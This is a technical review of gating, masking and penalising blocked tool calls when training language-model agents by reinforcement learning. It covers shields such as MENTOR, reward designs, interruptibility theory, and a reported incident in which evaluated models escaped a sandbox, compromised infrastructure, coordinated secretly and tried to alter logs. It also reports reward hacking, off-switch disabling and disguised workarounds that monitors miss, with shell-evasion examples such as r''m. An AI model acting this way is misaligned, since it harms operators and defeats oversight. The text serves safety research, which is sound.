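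In the game experiments, Huang and Ontañón tested agents that used the mask when sampling actions but not when training. On the smallest map, these agents earned more reward than correctly masked ones (59.6 against 40). But on the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Each update also changed the policy much more than it did with correct masking. A mismatch like this may go unnoticed on an easy task and cause problems on a harder one.

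### How recent training systems handle the mismatch

The most direct solution is to use the same mask when sampling tokens and when computing their new probabilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes doing this by saving the mask used at each token, although its masks remove very unlikely tokens, rather than unsafe ones, to improve the quality of the text. The paper reports that mismatched sets of tokens destabilise training and that saving the masks helps the model stay in one language, but it gives no figures for the effect.

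*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) applies the same principle to a conversational agent. The agent first picks a strategy from a fixed list of labels and then writes its reply. The trainer computes the old and new probabilities of the strategy over that list, and those of the reply over the full vocabulary. A tool-using agent could follow this pattern, with a mask on the tool name but not on its reasoning.

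A trainer doesn't need to save a mask that depends only on the text so far, since it can rebuild the mask from the grammar. If the mask also depends on files or earlier tool results, saving it is safer, because they may change before the update.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask during sampling, so its models produce only grammatical text, but it uses unmasked probabilities in both the rewards and the training loss. Masking can raise a token with a very low probability under the model to a probability near 1 because few alternatives remain, and the researchers want training to take account of the original low probability. Their loss has no ratio of new to old probabilities, so the clipping problem doesn't arise, though the extra term from $\log Z_\theta$ remains.

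This can be an advantage when the aim is to make the model prefer grammatical text by itself. Across three language tasks and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over the same models without that training, under the same grammar. But Tuccio and colleagues don't report a comparison with matched masks in their main experiments. The tasks, such as translating English into written sign-language notation, also need only one short output each, so the results don't show whether the approach would be stable over a coding episode with a hundred calls.

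### MENTOR: refusing a call or masking its tokens

MENTOR, the tool-call shield that Anand and colleagues build from written manuals, can either refuse a finished call or mask its tokens. It therefore offers a rare comparison of the two methods, though only at run time, not in training.

In temporal logic, the rule that the agent must check the distance before booking a trip from $x$ to $y$ becomes

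$$\neg\big(\text{booked\_train}(x,y) \vee \text{booked\_flight}(x,y)\big)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{checked\_distance}(x,y)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", means the agent can't book until it has checked the distance, and can't book at all if it never checks. Because the formula specifies the route, a check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Another formula requires that a booking eventually succeed.

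Three language-model agents produce the formulas. One translates the manual, another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. An ordinary program compares the formulas with the labels and sends conflicts back for revision. The choice of model for this work can greatly affect task completion. In one domain, the open model Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the formulas, and on 34% when Claude Sonnet had.

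MENTOR builds a game from these formulas, in which each position records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The solver computes a strategy template, which marks two kinds of tool at each position. Unsafe tools break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and progressing tools bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. At the start of a trip, both booking tools are unsafe and `check_distance` is progressing. The agent can still use any safe tool, including ones that make no progress.

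The tool `done`, which ends the task, is also unsafe until a booking succeeds. MENTOR can block `done`, but it can't make the agent book anything, for the same reason that Schneider's monitor can't make a seller deliver. In the experiments, MENTOR stopped blocking `done` after a set number of calls.

Arguments such as names and dates have too many possible values for the game, so the separate solver checks them against constraints such as

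$$\text{class} = \text{business} \ \rightarrow\ \text{business\_allowed}(h,x,y)$$

where the history $h$ must establish both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR accepts only a reason that the user gave. If the call fails the check, the solver looks for values that would pass, and the denial message suggests the same call with an economy seat.

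Anand and colleagues deliver these decisions in two ways. The prompt shield lets the model write the whole call, and then either runs it or returns a denial message. If a permitted call leaves a duty unfinished, the shield adds a reminder to the result. The token shield does this too, but it also changes the token probabilities while the model writes the call:

$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ is masked} \\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a progressing call} \\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

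The constant $\eta$ was 0.5 in the experiments. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows each time the agent puts off the progressing call. The shield masks part of a tool name only if every tool name starting that way is unsafe. When both booking tools are unsafe, it can mask their shared beginning `book_`. On a route shorter than 500 km, only flights are unsafe, so the shield has to wait until the model starts to write `flight`. It also can't rule out every bad combination of arguments in advance, so it checks the finished call as well.

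### Results on three benchmarks

Anand and colleagues ran MENTOR on three benchmarks with eight domains in total. The scores are again the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts, here for 39 healthcare tasks:

| Agent | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 23% | 92% | 79% |
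| Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 15% | 82% | 74% |

The prompt shield also did better than the token shield for all four agents on the banking tasks. On another benchmark, which has four domains, Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls despite the denial messages. The token shield helped it more there, raising its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. A refusal with a reason therefore seems to work at least as well as a mask for agents that can follow advice, while weaker agents can benefit from a mask.

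The comparison is imperfect because the token shield needed a different sampling setting from the prompt shield. Anand and colleagues also warn that the token shield can produce unexpected text if it doesn't fit a model's exact format for tool calls. It can also be slower. In one domain, the time per call rose from 0.6 to 2.3 seconds for Llama 3.1, but only from 10.0 to 10.5 seconds for Qwen3.

Proprietary agents, which the researchers tested only with the prompt shield, also improved. GPT-5.4 mini gained 14 to 27 percentage points in each of four domains, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3 to 14.

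The remaining two domains come from a benchmark whose scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls, so Anand and colleagues left them out of the main results. In a patient-registration domain, the agent registered a patient with details that contradicted its own lookups in 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the scorer accepted. This happened in none of the accepted runs with the prompt shield.

Much of the benefit probably comes from suggesting alternatives. On one flight-booking task, a gate with AgentSpec rules correctly blocked a business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, a gate that uses a language model as the judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

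The choice of model for labelling the tool results also greatly affected task completion. In one domain, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks on all three attempts when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but only 5% when an ordinary copy of Qwen3 did, which is worse than with no shield. With a small model fine-tuned for labelling, it completed 68%.

A trainer using the token shield would have to record the shield's boosts as well as its masks. Suppose `check_distance` has probability 0.2, another safe tool 0.1 and the forbidden tools together 0.7. After the forbidden tools are masked, a boost of 0.5 raises the score of `check_distance` to 0.7. Rescaling the two remaining scores to add up to 1 gives `check_distance` a probability of 0.875, whereas a trainer that did not account for the shield would record 0.2.

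### Where masks suit and where they fail

Masks work best on tool names, because an agent has few of them and the harness has a complete list. Masks also suit arguments chosen from a list, such as branch names or a choice between the test and production databases. The list can be long; Tuccio and colleagues used one with 16,120 entries. It can also change during an episode, so the harness could rebuild the list of folders before each deletion and leave out any symbolic links.

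Masking is poorly suited to free-form shell text because the mask has to be applied before the model has finished writing the command. After `rm -rf /`, the model might continue with the path of a temporary folder or of someone's home directory. The mask has to allow `rm -rf /` because the command could still end safely. If the model would then write the home directory's path, the mask can only force it to write some other path, as with the forced deletion of `build`.

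Banning particular words doesn't help much either. The shell treats `r''m` as `rm`, and `find build -delete` removes the `build` folder without using `rm`. Masking `rm` shifts its probability to other continuations, some of which may do the same damage. The model also gets no denial message, so its context contains no reason to abandon the deletion.

A developer can write a grammar that allows only a small part of the shell, such as `ls`, `grep` and `pytest` on listed folders. The agent then has a fixed set of tools and loses most of what makes a shell useful. Even this set isn't entirely safe, because `pytest`, like `make`, runs files that the agent may have just edited.

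For most coding agents, it is better to mask the tool names and listed arguments and to check shell commands once they are complete. If a command fails the check, the harness can return a denial message or discard the command and draw another. Redrawing leads to the same mismatch as masking, since the accepted command was more likely with redrawing than under the model alone. This mismatch is harder to correct than the one from masking, because the trainer can only estimate the total probability of permitted commands from how many commands the harness discarded.

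## How should a blocked action count in the reward?

When a gate blocks a finished command, the harness has to return something in place of the result, and the trainer has to decide how the command affects the update. Suppose the gate blocks `rm -rf build`. The designer has six main choices:

| Treatment | What the agent gets back | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the proposal | A denial message or a substitute's output | Subtracts an amount from the reward because the agent proposed the deletion |
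| Credit the proposal | The output of a substitute, such as moving the folder to the trash | Treats the deletion as if it had earned the substitute's reward |
| Train on the substitute | The output of the substitute | Changes the probability of the substitute and ignores the deletion |
| Drop it silently | Empty output | Uses the episode's ordinary score |
| Deny and continue | A denial message | Uses the episode's ordinary score |
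| End the episode | Nothing more | Uses whatever score the designer gives an unfinished episode, often 0 |

Some of these combine. For example, a designer can return a denial message and also subtract a penalty.

### Replaced actions in shield research

With Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield, the agent always learns from the action that ran and the reward it earned. They describe two options for the unsafe action that the shield replaced.

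One option is to give a blocked action a negative reward. The agent then learns that the action is a bad choice in that state without carrying it out. But the final policy may still choose it, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The other option is to give the unsafe action the same reward as its replacement. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield replaces each one with a safe one, and an optimal policy may well include them. Punishment makes unsafe proposals less likely, but neither option guarantees safety without the shield, so it has to stay on in both cases.

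Punishment can also make the agent worse at its task. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated robot to visit two regions of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Agents proposed either one action at a time or a ranked list of three. Only the agent with ranked lists and no penalties found the best path. But on a smaller grid, a shielded agent with penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties didn't.

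### Four kinds of training record

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey 47 works on gates with hard guarantees and compare several methods on small control problems. Their agents learn from records of single steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the agent proposes $a$ and the gate runs $a^\varphi$ instead, the trainer can store the step in four ways:

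| Name | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $a$ | $r(s,a^\varphi)$ |
| Adaption penalty | $a$ | $r(s,a^\varphi)$ plus a negative penalty |
| Safe action | $a^\varphi$ | $r(s,a^\varphi)$ |
| Both | One record for $a$ and one for $a^\varphi$ | With the penalty for $a$, without it for $a^\varphi$ |

The next state is always the one that the environment really reached. Alshiekh and colleagues' punishment option corresponds to "both".

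The naive record changes the problem that the agent is learning to solve. If the gate picks a substitute $\tilde{a}$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde{a} \mid s)$, the expected reward for proposing $a$ becomes

$$r_\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ passes the gate} \\ \sum_{\tilde{a}} \pi_r(\tilde{a}\mid s)\, r(s,\tilde{a}) & \text{if the gate blocks } a \end{cases}$$

The lower line doesn't depend on $a$, so all blocked actions in a state look equally good to the agent, however dangerous they are. If the substitute tends to be better than the agent's own safe choices, the agent gains by proposing a forbidden action so that the gate replaces it.

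Krasowski and colleagues tested the four records on a pendulum and a simulated four-rotor drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Averaged over the algorithms, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on the drone task, and a constant penalty was enough.

The results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are the most relevant to language models. PPO uses the clipped objective from the section on masking and assumes that the current policy generated the training data, as many methods for language models do. The table shows test flights after training, with the gate still on and replacing blocked actions with random safe ones. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps at which the gate intervened.

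| Record | PPO with continuous actions | PPO with a fixed list of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| Safe action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) |

Training on the substitute action did worst. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a random substitute is often an action the policy was unlikely to choose, which breaks PPO's assumption. Training on the substitute also never penalizes the unsafe proposal, which may be why the agents kept proposing unsafe actions at more than 80% of steps.

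The choice of record made little difference for two algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions. The penalty didn't always raise PPO's reward. When the gate used a fixed backup controller as the substitute, PPO with continuous actions scored −0.31 with the penalty and −0.27 without it, a small difference given the variation in the results. Interventions still fell from 27% to 8% with the penalty.

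Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording the safe action only for algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions. They warn that other environments may need more careful tuning, and that a penalty could fail altogether if the agent finds a way to raise its reward without doing what the designer intended.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has to get rid of some outdated compiled files. It can rebuild the project, a safe route that leads to a pass 90% of the time, or it can try to delete `build`, which the gate blocks. After a block, it recovers and passes the tests 80% of the time. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, any penalty is 0.5, and a substitute works as well as the safe route. (All these numbers are invented.)

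If the agent tries both routes equally often, the average reward in a large group is halfway between the two returns. The advantages in the table follow from the earlier formula.

| Treatment | Return of blocked route | Group average | Difference from average (safe, blocked) | Advantage (safe, blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode with a score of 0 | 0 | 0.45 | +0.45, −0.45 | +0.90, −0.90 |
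| Deny, continue and penalise | 0.3 | 0.60 | +0.30, −0.30 | +0.65, −0.65 |
| Drop silently, or deny without a penalty | 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.14, −0.14 |
| Credit with the substitute's reward | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ending the episode discourages the blocked route most, and a penalty also discourages it strongly. If the episode continues without a penalty, the agent is deterred only because it sometimes fails to recover. Crediting the proposed deletion with the substitute's reward doesn't discourage the blocked route at all. Training on the substitute doesn't either, because the update doesn't include the proposed deletion.

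In general, if the safe route succeeds with probability $p$, the agent recovers from a block with probability $q$, and the penalty is $\lambda$, training discourages the blocked route when

$$q - \lambda < p$$

The signal from an unpenalised block is also noisy. In groups of eight attempts, four on each route, the blocked route earns less than the safe one in about 44% of groups, the same in 40% and more in 16%. Training will probably move the model away from the blocked route eventually, but those 16% of groups push it towards that route. With the 0.5 penalty, only about 0.2% of groups do.

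A large penalty, however, can also discourage recovery after a block. An agent that recovers and passes the tests earns 0.5, which is below the group average of 0.6. Because the whole attempt has one advantage, the update makes every command in it less likely, including the sensible ones that followed the denial. With a penalty of 0.2, the same attempt earns 0.8 against an average of 0.75, so the update reinforces the recovery. The blocked route still averages only 0.6, so training discourages it overall. In this example, any penalty below $2 - p - q = 0.3$ reinforces successful recoveries while still discouraging the blocked route overall.

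### What changes for a language model

A quadrotor agent can earn a reward at every step, but a coding agent usually gets one score at the end of an attempt. The action that replaces a blocked command then has no reward of its own. Unless the trainer handles blocks specially, it credits the blocked command with the advantage of the whole attempt.

The trainer can avoid this by leaving the blocked command's tokens out of the loss, as it already does with tool output. The update then doesn't directly change how likely the model is to propose the command, but it still reinforces the reasoning that led to the command unless the trainer leaves those tokens out too.

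The proposed text also stays in the model's context. For example, a gate might replace `rm -rf build` with a command that moves the folder to the trash. If the context shows the original command followed by the substitute's output, the agent may later assume that the files were permanently deleted. If the harness writes the substitute into the context instead, the model's reasoning still ends with a plan to delete the folder. Training on the substitute would then teach the model to plan one command and write another. The poor PPO results are another reason not to train on the substitute, although they come from a simulated drone.

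Silent dropping is worse, because it gives the agent false information about its environment. `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent can't distinguish a dropped command from a successful deletion. It may compile the project with the outdated files still in `build`, then search the source code for an error that isn't there. The 80% recovery rate in the example is probably too high for silent dropping. Training on such episodes might also teach a model to repeat commands or distrust their output. Discarding the command and letting the model generate another avoids the false information, but the model then learns nothing about the rule.

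A denial message can help the agent with its task as well as report the block. The messages in MENTOR, for example, suggest a permitted call. But if this help raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 80%, then by the condition above, training will favour getting blocked unless the penalty exceeds 0.2. The designer could avoid this by putting the same advice in the prompt for every attempt.

### Feedback compared with termination

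*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback with termination for agents that were already trained. Its guard, TS-Guard, is a language model that checks each tool call before it runs. It reports whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injected instruction, and how safe the call is, with brief reasoning. The researchers trained the guard by reinforcement learning on labelled tool calls but didn't train the agents it protects.

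Their system, TS-Flow, returns this report to the agent, which can then choose a different action. They compared it with LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail that ends the run when it detects an attack. The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed under prompt-injection attacks, with TS-Guard as the guard in both systems. The ASB benchmark places injected instructions either in the user's request (direct) or in tool results (indirect).

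| Agent and benchmark | No guard | End the run | Feedback and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 42.6% | 36.5% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB direct | 18.8% | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB indirect | 52.3% | 50.0% | 58.1% |

Agents completed more tasks with feedback than with termination in every row. Attacks succeeded more often with feedback, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both systems kept the attack success rate below 8%, compared with 18% to 95% for unguarded agents.

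The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also ran a separate input filter, which may have caused some of the lost tasks. On a benchmark of harmful user requests, termination did slightly better: GPT-4o refused 96.6% of requests under termination and 94.3% under feedback. This makes sense, since a wholly harmful request has no legitimate task to save.

The content of the message also mattered. Mou and colleagues compared the full report with a bare safety rating on indirect attacks against the Qwen agent. The full report reduced attack success from 86.5% to 7.0%, but the rating alone reduced it only to 26.0%. Task completion with the rating alone was 52.5%, almost the same as with no guard.

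False blocks can still do harm even when the agent gets feedback. The researchers also ran TS-Flow with another guard, ShieldAgent-THU (a different system from ShieldAgent). Judging by their accuracy figures, it flags about 54% of safe tool calls in logs from AgentDojo, compared with 7% for TS-Guard. The Qwen agent completed 26.4% of AgentDojo tasks with ShieldAgent-THU and 42.6% with no guard. False alarms may not account for the whole drop, because ShieldAgent-THU may also give less useful explanations.

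Mou and colleagues also measured the Qwen agent's uncertainty about each next token. It fell steadily during an episode without a guard, but rose at risky steps with TS-Flow. They take this as a sign that feedback encourages exploration. If the same happened in training, attempts would differ more after a denial, which could help the trainer tell good recoveries from bad ones. But agents sometimes ignore the feedback, and the researchers leave joint training of the agent and guard to future work.

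### Denial limits in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a compromise that Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and the user takes over. If there is no user interface, the process terminates instead.

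False blocks do much less harm when the agent can continue after a denial. Anthropic says that a false block makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another way. At the classifier's false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would make 250 gated calls on average before its first false block, but 5,000 before its twentieth. Three false blocks in a row are more likely than you would expect from the 0.4% rate, because an agent often retries with a similar command, which the classifier may block for the same mistaken reason.

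The limit on consecutive denials mainly stops agents that keep attempting blocked actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent follows a denial with another blocked action 20% of the time, and a second agent does so 90% of the time. After an initial denial, the first agent would reach three in a row in 4% of cases and the second in 81%. A trainer who gave terminated episodes a score of 0 would therefore penalise persistence much more than a single mistake. Anthropic's limits come from a deployed product, so the best limits for training could be different.

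Training with the same rule would also let the agent practice recovering from denials, which it can't do if every training episode ends at the first block.

### Penalties and false blocks

A penalty for each block also applies to harmless actions that the gate stops by mistake. At auto mode's false-block rate, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the reward by an average of 0.002 for every harmless call the gate checks, or 0.2 over 100 such calls.

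This in effect slightly penalizes the use of gated tools. If an agent's test runs go through the gate, ten extra runs incur an average total penalty of 0.02, so they raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a pass by more than two percentage points. Training could therefore make the agent check its work less often.

Reducing the penalty helps less than you might expect. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass the tests, but one of them had a false block. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. With a penalty $\lambda$, the blocked attempt's reward is $0.875\lambda$ below the average, and the standard deviation is about $0.331\lambda$. Its advantage is

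$$\hat{A} = \frac{-0.875\lambda}{0.331\lambda} \approx -2.65$$

The $\lambda$ cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 discourages the attempt almost as strongly as a penalty of 0.5. This problem would be common on easy tasks. If each attempt contains 100 harmless gated calls and false blocks are independent, about 96% of groups in which every attempt passes would have false blocks in some attempts but not others. The updates from those groups would depend entirely on the gate's mistakes.

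The trainer could skip the division by the standard deviation, so that a small penalty has a small effect. It could also penalise only blocks from precise rules that make very few false blocks, and leave the classifier's other denials unpenalised. A third option is to penalise an agent only for repeating a blocked command after reading the reason. All three ideas follow from the arithmetic and still need testing on language-model agents.

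Random false blocks partly average out over many updates, though they still lower the average reward for gated calls. If the gate always blocks a harmless command, however, the error doesn't average out, and a penalty teaches the agent to avoid that command. The penalty improved results on the quadrotor even though Krasowski and colleagues' gates can also block safe actions, so some false blocks are tolerable. But the quadrotor had to learn only one simple task, whereas a coding agent may need the blocked command in many projects.

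### Graders that see only the final result

A grader that checks only the patch can give a reward of 1 to an agent that never tries a dangerous command, one that tries it and recovers from the denial, and one that does damage outside the patch.

A penalty for blocked actions lowers the reward of an agent that tries a forbidden action and is blocked, but not of one whose forbidden action gets past the gate. For example, if the penalty is 0.5 and the gate catches `rm -rf` but misses `rm -r -f`, the agent loses 0.5 for the first command, which deletes nothing, and nothing for the second, which deletes the files. The update then favours the command that the gate misses, which could teach the agent to get round the gate.

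The quadrotor benchmark couldn't reveal this problem because Krasowski and colleagues assume a safety check that may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. An agent can't exploit such a check to get an unsafe action through, but command lists and classifiers can accept unsafe actions.

Ending the episode may not deter the agent either. An agent that has already fixed the bug might try to delete `build` only to tidy up. If the gate then ends the episode, the patch can still pass and earn 1. To get the return of 0 in the worked example, the designer has to override the grader, which denies a correct fix its reward, possibly because of a false block.

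A more direct approach is to add a check for damage. The trainer could compare files outside the project before and after the episode, and lower the reward if it finds losses that the task didn't require. This would penalise missed hazards, which a penalty for blocks can't do, and it wouldn't penalise false blocks. It would still miss damage to remote services unless the trainer could inspect those too.

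## Does training behind a gate teach an agent to respect it or to work around it?

An agent that loses reward when a gate blocks it can regain that reward by no longer proposing what the gate blocks or by finding a route the gate doesn't catch. Which it learns depends on the learning algorithm and on how the trainer scores each behavior.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an agent that a person can interrupt with a red button. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to prevent them, for example by disabling the button. A safely interruptible agent is one whose final policy is as good as if nobody had interrupted its training. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, already has this property. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, needs a small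 change to have it.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel. The short route passes a supervisor, who stops the robot half the time and so ends the episode with no reward. A detour avoids the supervisor but earns only 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) Both algorithms value an action by adding its reward $R$ to the estimated value of what comes next, but they estimate that value differently:

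$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } R + \gamma\, Q(s',A')$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $A'$ is the action that ran next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, which is to walk past the supervisor, so without discounting it values the short route at 1. Sarsa averages over the actions that ran, including the stops, so it values the short route at 0.5. The Sarsa robot therefore takes the detour, while the Q-learning robot takes the short route.

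Whether the detour is good depends on why the supervisor is there. The robot has learned to avoid a hazard if the floor is wet, but to avoid inspection if the supervisor is inspecting parcels. The reward is 0.8 in both cases, so the training signal is the same.

### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to anything that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. They add one element to the usual Markov decision process:

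$$\tilde{\mathcal{M}} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$$

$P_S$ gives the probability of each next state, as usual. The new element, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that action $a$ runs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without a gate, it is $\pi(a \mid s)$. With an action mask, it is $\pi$ rescaled over the permitted actions. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's network or tests it elsewhere before letting it act.

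An agent can avoid modification by steering towards states where there is less of it, for example by hiding from the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive instead changes its immediate behaviour, or even the structure of its policy, so that the supervisor doesn't step in. They prove which incentives each training objective creates:

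| Objective | Example | Response to modified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise total reward | Evolution strategies, which vary the policy and keep what scores well | Can show both incentives |
| Assume the best next action | Q-learning | Ignores modification |
| Draw the next action from the agent's own policy | "Virtual" Sarsa | Ignores modification |
| Use the next action that ran | "Empirical" Sarsa | Avoids states where it expects modification later, but ignores modification of the current action |

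They tested the algorithms on a problem with three states. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. But whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

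Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the problem.

| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
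| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Under the penalty, the reward maximiser learned to behave well only where the supervisor was checking. Q-learning earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt call it arguably preferable because its constant failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Ignoring modification also has a drawback. In two small grid games, agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, whereas those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies learned to disable it. But the Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents also drank a bottle of whisky that made their later moves erratic, because they ignored that modification as well.

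### Where language-model training fits

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, seem to belong with reward maximisation, though Langlois and Everitt don't discuss them. The update described earlier uses the total reward each attempt earned with the gate in place, and never estimates what an action would have been worth without the gate. For the delivery robot, attempts on the short route average 0.5 and detours earn 0.8, so the update favours the detour.

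Switching to Q-learning would keep the supervisor from affecting what the robot learns, but only if the trainer records the action that ran. If the trainer records the proposed action instead, as language-model trainers normally do, the data show the robot trying to walk past and earning nothing half the time, so it still learns to take the detour.

The three-state result carries over less directly, because the supervisor's test takes place outside the episode and the policy-gradient formula gives credit only to actions inside it. An agent with separate probabilities for each state would be rewarded for exploiting the flaw whenever it landed in simulation, would then fail every test, and would probably end up preferring simulation, like empirical Sarsa. A language model uses the same weights everywhere, so behaviour learned in one setting can appear in the other, which makes the outcome harder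 to predict. By contrast, actions that conceal a violation within an episode earn the same credit as the agent's other actions.

The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a small table of states and actions, and that the agent visits every entry infinitely often. Language-model training meets neither assumption. It can reinforce only the workarounds that the model samples, though a model trained on a lot of text about computer security may sample quite a few.

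### How rewards reinforce workarounds and concealment

Suppose a restriction blocks something that a task seems to need, and of eight attempts, seven fail and one passes by getting round the restriction. If the pass earns full reward, the workaround gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four other attempts had passed without a workaround, the workaround's advantage would be only +0.77, and if all eight had passed, it would be zero. Training therefore reinforces workarounds most strongly on tasks the agent can hardly ever solve as intended.

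A trainer can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ when a monitor detects a workaround. If the monitor detects it with probability $d$, and an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, a workaround that always passes still pays better when

$$1 - d\lambda > p$$

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of $p = 0.3$ and the penalty for a detected workaround is $\lambda = 1$, which cancels the reward. An open workaround that the monitor catches 90% of the time earns 0.1 on average, less than honest work, so training would discourage it. A disguised workaround that the monitor catches 20% of the time earns 0.8, so training would encourage it. A penalty above 3.5 would make the disguised workaround worse than honest work, but no penalty helps if the monitor never catches it. Larger penalties also take more reward away from honest runs that the monitor flags by mistake.

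Even without an explicit penalty, training behind a gate can teach an agent to use workarounds that the gate misses, because those are the only workarounds that can pass the task. Leaving detected attempts out of the update removes the direct penalty, but undetected attempts still earn full reward.

Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier case where an agent began to defeat a learned action filter by producing adversarial examples, inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes. That agent was not a language model either. Most of the evidence on language models comes from the laboratories' own investigations in 2026, and most of the restrictions involved were sandboxes and missing tools rather than gates that return a denial message.

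### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the environment's controls and compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks, and they shared information on a message board they had improvised on an internal service.

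This happened in testing, where no reward was changing the weights, so OpenAI looked for causes in earlier training runs. Its technical report describes an agent tasked with recreating a software library without access to the original. The agent got past the restriction, copied the original and submitted it, earning a positive reward that reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to set the time of a post on a practice website, but its interface had no control for this. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

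OpenAI then had automated reviewers search the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, in millions of recorded attempts. In the runs that led to the models in the incident, cheating became more common as training went on. Out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure also became more common in one of these runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

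The tasks that agents discussed on the message board fit the arithmetic above. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed. Participation could also rise with task difficulty and with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed. OpenAI says agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. To an agent, a tool that a gate blocks may look much like a broken one, unless the denial message makes the difference clear.

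Models also sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used, and that models described these attempts openly in their reasoning. Almost all the attempts targeted automated graders, with little evidence that models tried to mislead human reviewers. This is what you would expect if training had rewarded cheating that graders missed, but OpenAI doesn't show that penalties for detection caused the concealment.

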